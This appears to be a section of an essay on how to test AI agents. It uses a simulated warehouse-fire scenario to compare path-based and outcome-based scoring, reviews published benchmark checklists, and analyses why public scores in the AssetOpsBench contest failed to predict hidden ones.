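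In the second run, the agent asks at minute 1 whether anyone besides the staff might be inside, learns about the electrician and requests a second crew. At minute 4 it asks about the smoke and sends a firefighter to the back, and the firefighter there reports the hot wall. At minute 6 it moves the crew to the back door, and they bring the electrician out at minute 9. But traffic delays the second crew by five minutes, and all the stock burns.

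| Measure | Points available | First run | Second run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learns about the electrician by minute 6 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Requests a second crew by minute 3 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Changes the plan by minute 8 (5 points lost per minute after that) | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Leaves no crew inside on an untenable plan | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Nobody hurt | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Stock saved | 10 | 5 | 0 |
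| Total | 100 | 35 | 90 |

The first run scores higher on outcomes alone, 35 points to 30, but it does so by luck. Suppose the simulator lets the electrician escape unaided in three runs out of ten and delays the second crew in one out of ten. Over a hundred runs, the first agent's approach would leave him inside about 70 times, and outcome scores alone would probably rank the agents correctly. Scoring the path ranks them correctly with far fewer runs, but the points reflect the designers' judgement of which steps matter.

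The testers could also stop both runs at minute 7 and ask copies of the agents where the fire is, who is inside and what will happen in the next five minutes. If the first agent's copy places the fire at the dock, the testers can give the same model a static question that describes the water and the dark smoke. A correct answer would mean that the model had the knowledge but didn't use it during the run.

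Other versions of the scenario prevent the agent from succeeding by learning a single response. In one, the fire really is at the dock, so pulling the crew away loses the building. In another, the roof is already weak, and the right decision is to keep everyone outside and wait for specialist equipment. Four versions with 25 runs each make 100 runs per model. Because the crews in these runs are simulated, the agent would also have to be tested with real firefighters before a fire service used it. Real crews mishear orders, act on their own initiative and sometimes know better than the agent.

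### Published checklists

Several published proposals overlap with these criteria, although most were written to improve benchmarks in general. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist of 2025 includes checks for whether a task can be solved only with the ability under test and whether a passing score means the agent succeeded. The warehouse scenario needs both because an agent that always sends someone to the back might pass the misleading version without understanding the smoke. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, so testing it requires repeated runs and altered conditions.

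In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) argue that variation between runs is information about the agent, not just noise to average away. They also warn that a failure may come from an ambiguous task or a broken test harness. They point out that the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to follow "standardised protocols" but doesn't specify what an evaluation must contain.

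The benchmark designer Ofir Press advises that the best models should score no more than 10% on a new benchmark. This leaves room to measure progress, but it is poor advice for forecasting performance at work. A hospital, for example, needs test cases in roughly the proportions that it sees in practice, including many easy ones, plus a separate set of rare and dangerous cases.

*Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, by Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, bases its criteria on theories of public administration. A benchmark for government agents should use realistic tasks that are drawn from public-sector work and linked into processes, and it should report cost and fairness as well as success. In 2026 Rystrøm and colleagues checked 1,304 papers on agent benchmarks with the help of a language model and found none that met all the criteria. They also draw on a review of construct validity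 led by Andrew Bean, who also led the British chatbot trial. According to the review, benchmark makers should define what they are measuring, sample representative tasks, choose suitable measures and report statistical uncertainty.

The eight criteria above omit fairness and running cost, which also matter. An agent could handle emergencies competently on average and still respond more slowly to callers with poor English. Testers can check this by changing only the caller's language between otherwise identical runs. *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2026) also lists cost, safety and robustness among the main gaps in current tests. None of these proposals gives as much weight as the eight criteria do to misleading early evidence or to time passing while the agent decides, perhaps because they were written with office and software work in mind.

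### A contest whose public scores didn't predict the hidden ones

A test can meet most of the criteria on a checklist and still rank systems unreliably. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika et al., 2026) examines a contest for agents that maintain industrial equipment such as chillers. Every team used the same language model, Llama 3 70B, and changed the software around it. One track focused on improving the agents' plans, and the other on improving how the agents carried them out. Teams practised on 11 public scenarios, and the organisers then ran each team's best entry on 11 hidden ones involving unfamiliar equipment.

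| | Planning | Execution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teams compared | 20 | 13 |
| Average public score | 54.0 | 54.6 |
| Average hidden score | 42.7 | 53.2 |
| Rank correlation between the two | 0.69 | −0.13 |

The public planning scores were too high but predicted much of the teams' ranking. The public execution scores predicted the average almost exactly but apparently did not predict the ranking at all. One team fell from 73% to 45%, while two others rose from 45% to 64%.

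Patel and colleagues conclude from a correlation of −0.13 that public execution scores carry no signal about hidden performance, but with 13 teams, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. The public scores took only five different values, and each of the 11 scenarios was worth about 9 points, so the team that fell had failed just three more scenarios. Choosing each team's best public result also favoured lucky entries. The result is better evidence that 11 scenarios are too few than that simulated tests can't predict performance. Because the teams changed the harness around one old model, the result also can't show whether the public scenarios would have ranked different models correctly.

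The contest's scoring formula was also flawed. One component was meant to count for 10% of the score but had almost no effect, because its scale ran from 0 to 1 while the others ran from 0 to 100. Correcting the scale would have swapped the top two teams. Patel and colleagues tried 80 combinations of weights and scales, and the official winner came first in only 44% of them. By their own assessment, the contest fully met six of the ten requirements on a checklist that appeared after it ended, partly met two, and missed two about the robustness of the scoring. The designers of the warehouse test should also check whether reasonable changes to their points would change which agent wins.

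### Cost, reproducibility and narrow simulators

Static questions can reduce the cost of evaluation if they are used as a first stage. An agent that doesn't know what dark smoke means is unlikely to direct the response to a fire well, so testers can reject it before running any simulations. Agents that pass go through simulations, and only the best one or two need a trial with people. The amount of testing should also depend on the harm an error could do. An agent that proposes meeting times, with a person confirming each one, doesn't need a hundred simulation runs and a panel of 15 experts.

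Reproducibility is a more serious difficulty, because a conversation with a simulated colleague can go differently each time, whereas an answer key always gives the same answers the same score. Testers can fix the random events, use the same version of each simulated person, and publish the test harness and complete logs. Others should be able to reproduce the spread of results, but they can't expect identical runs. Publishing the scenarios also lets developers train on them. A reasonable compromise is to release old scenarios and keep current ones secret, as long as outside auditors can inspect the secret ones.

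Narrow simulators are the hardest problem. An agent may score well by learning how one simulator's fires behave, without getting better at handling real fires. More runs in the same simulator would only measure that skill more precisely. Testers can hold back whole types of scenario, as the AssetOpsBench organisers did with unfamiliar equipment, and use a second simulator built by a different team. If the ranking of agents changes between the two simulators, neither ranking is a safe basis for choosing an agent. Even if the ranking stays the same, both teams may have left out the same feature of real fires, and only results from real use can reveal that.
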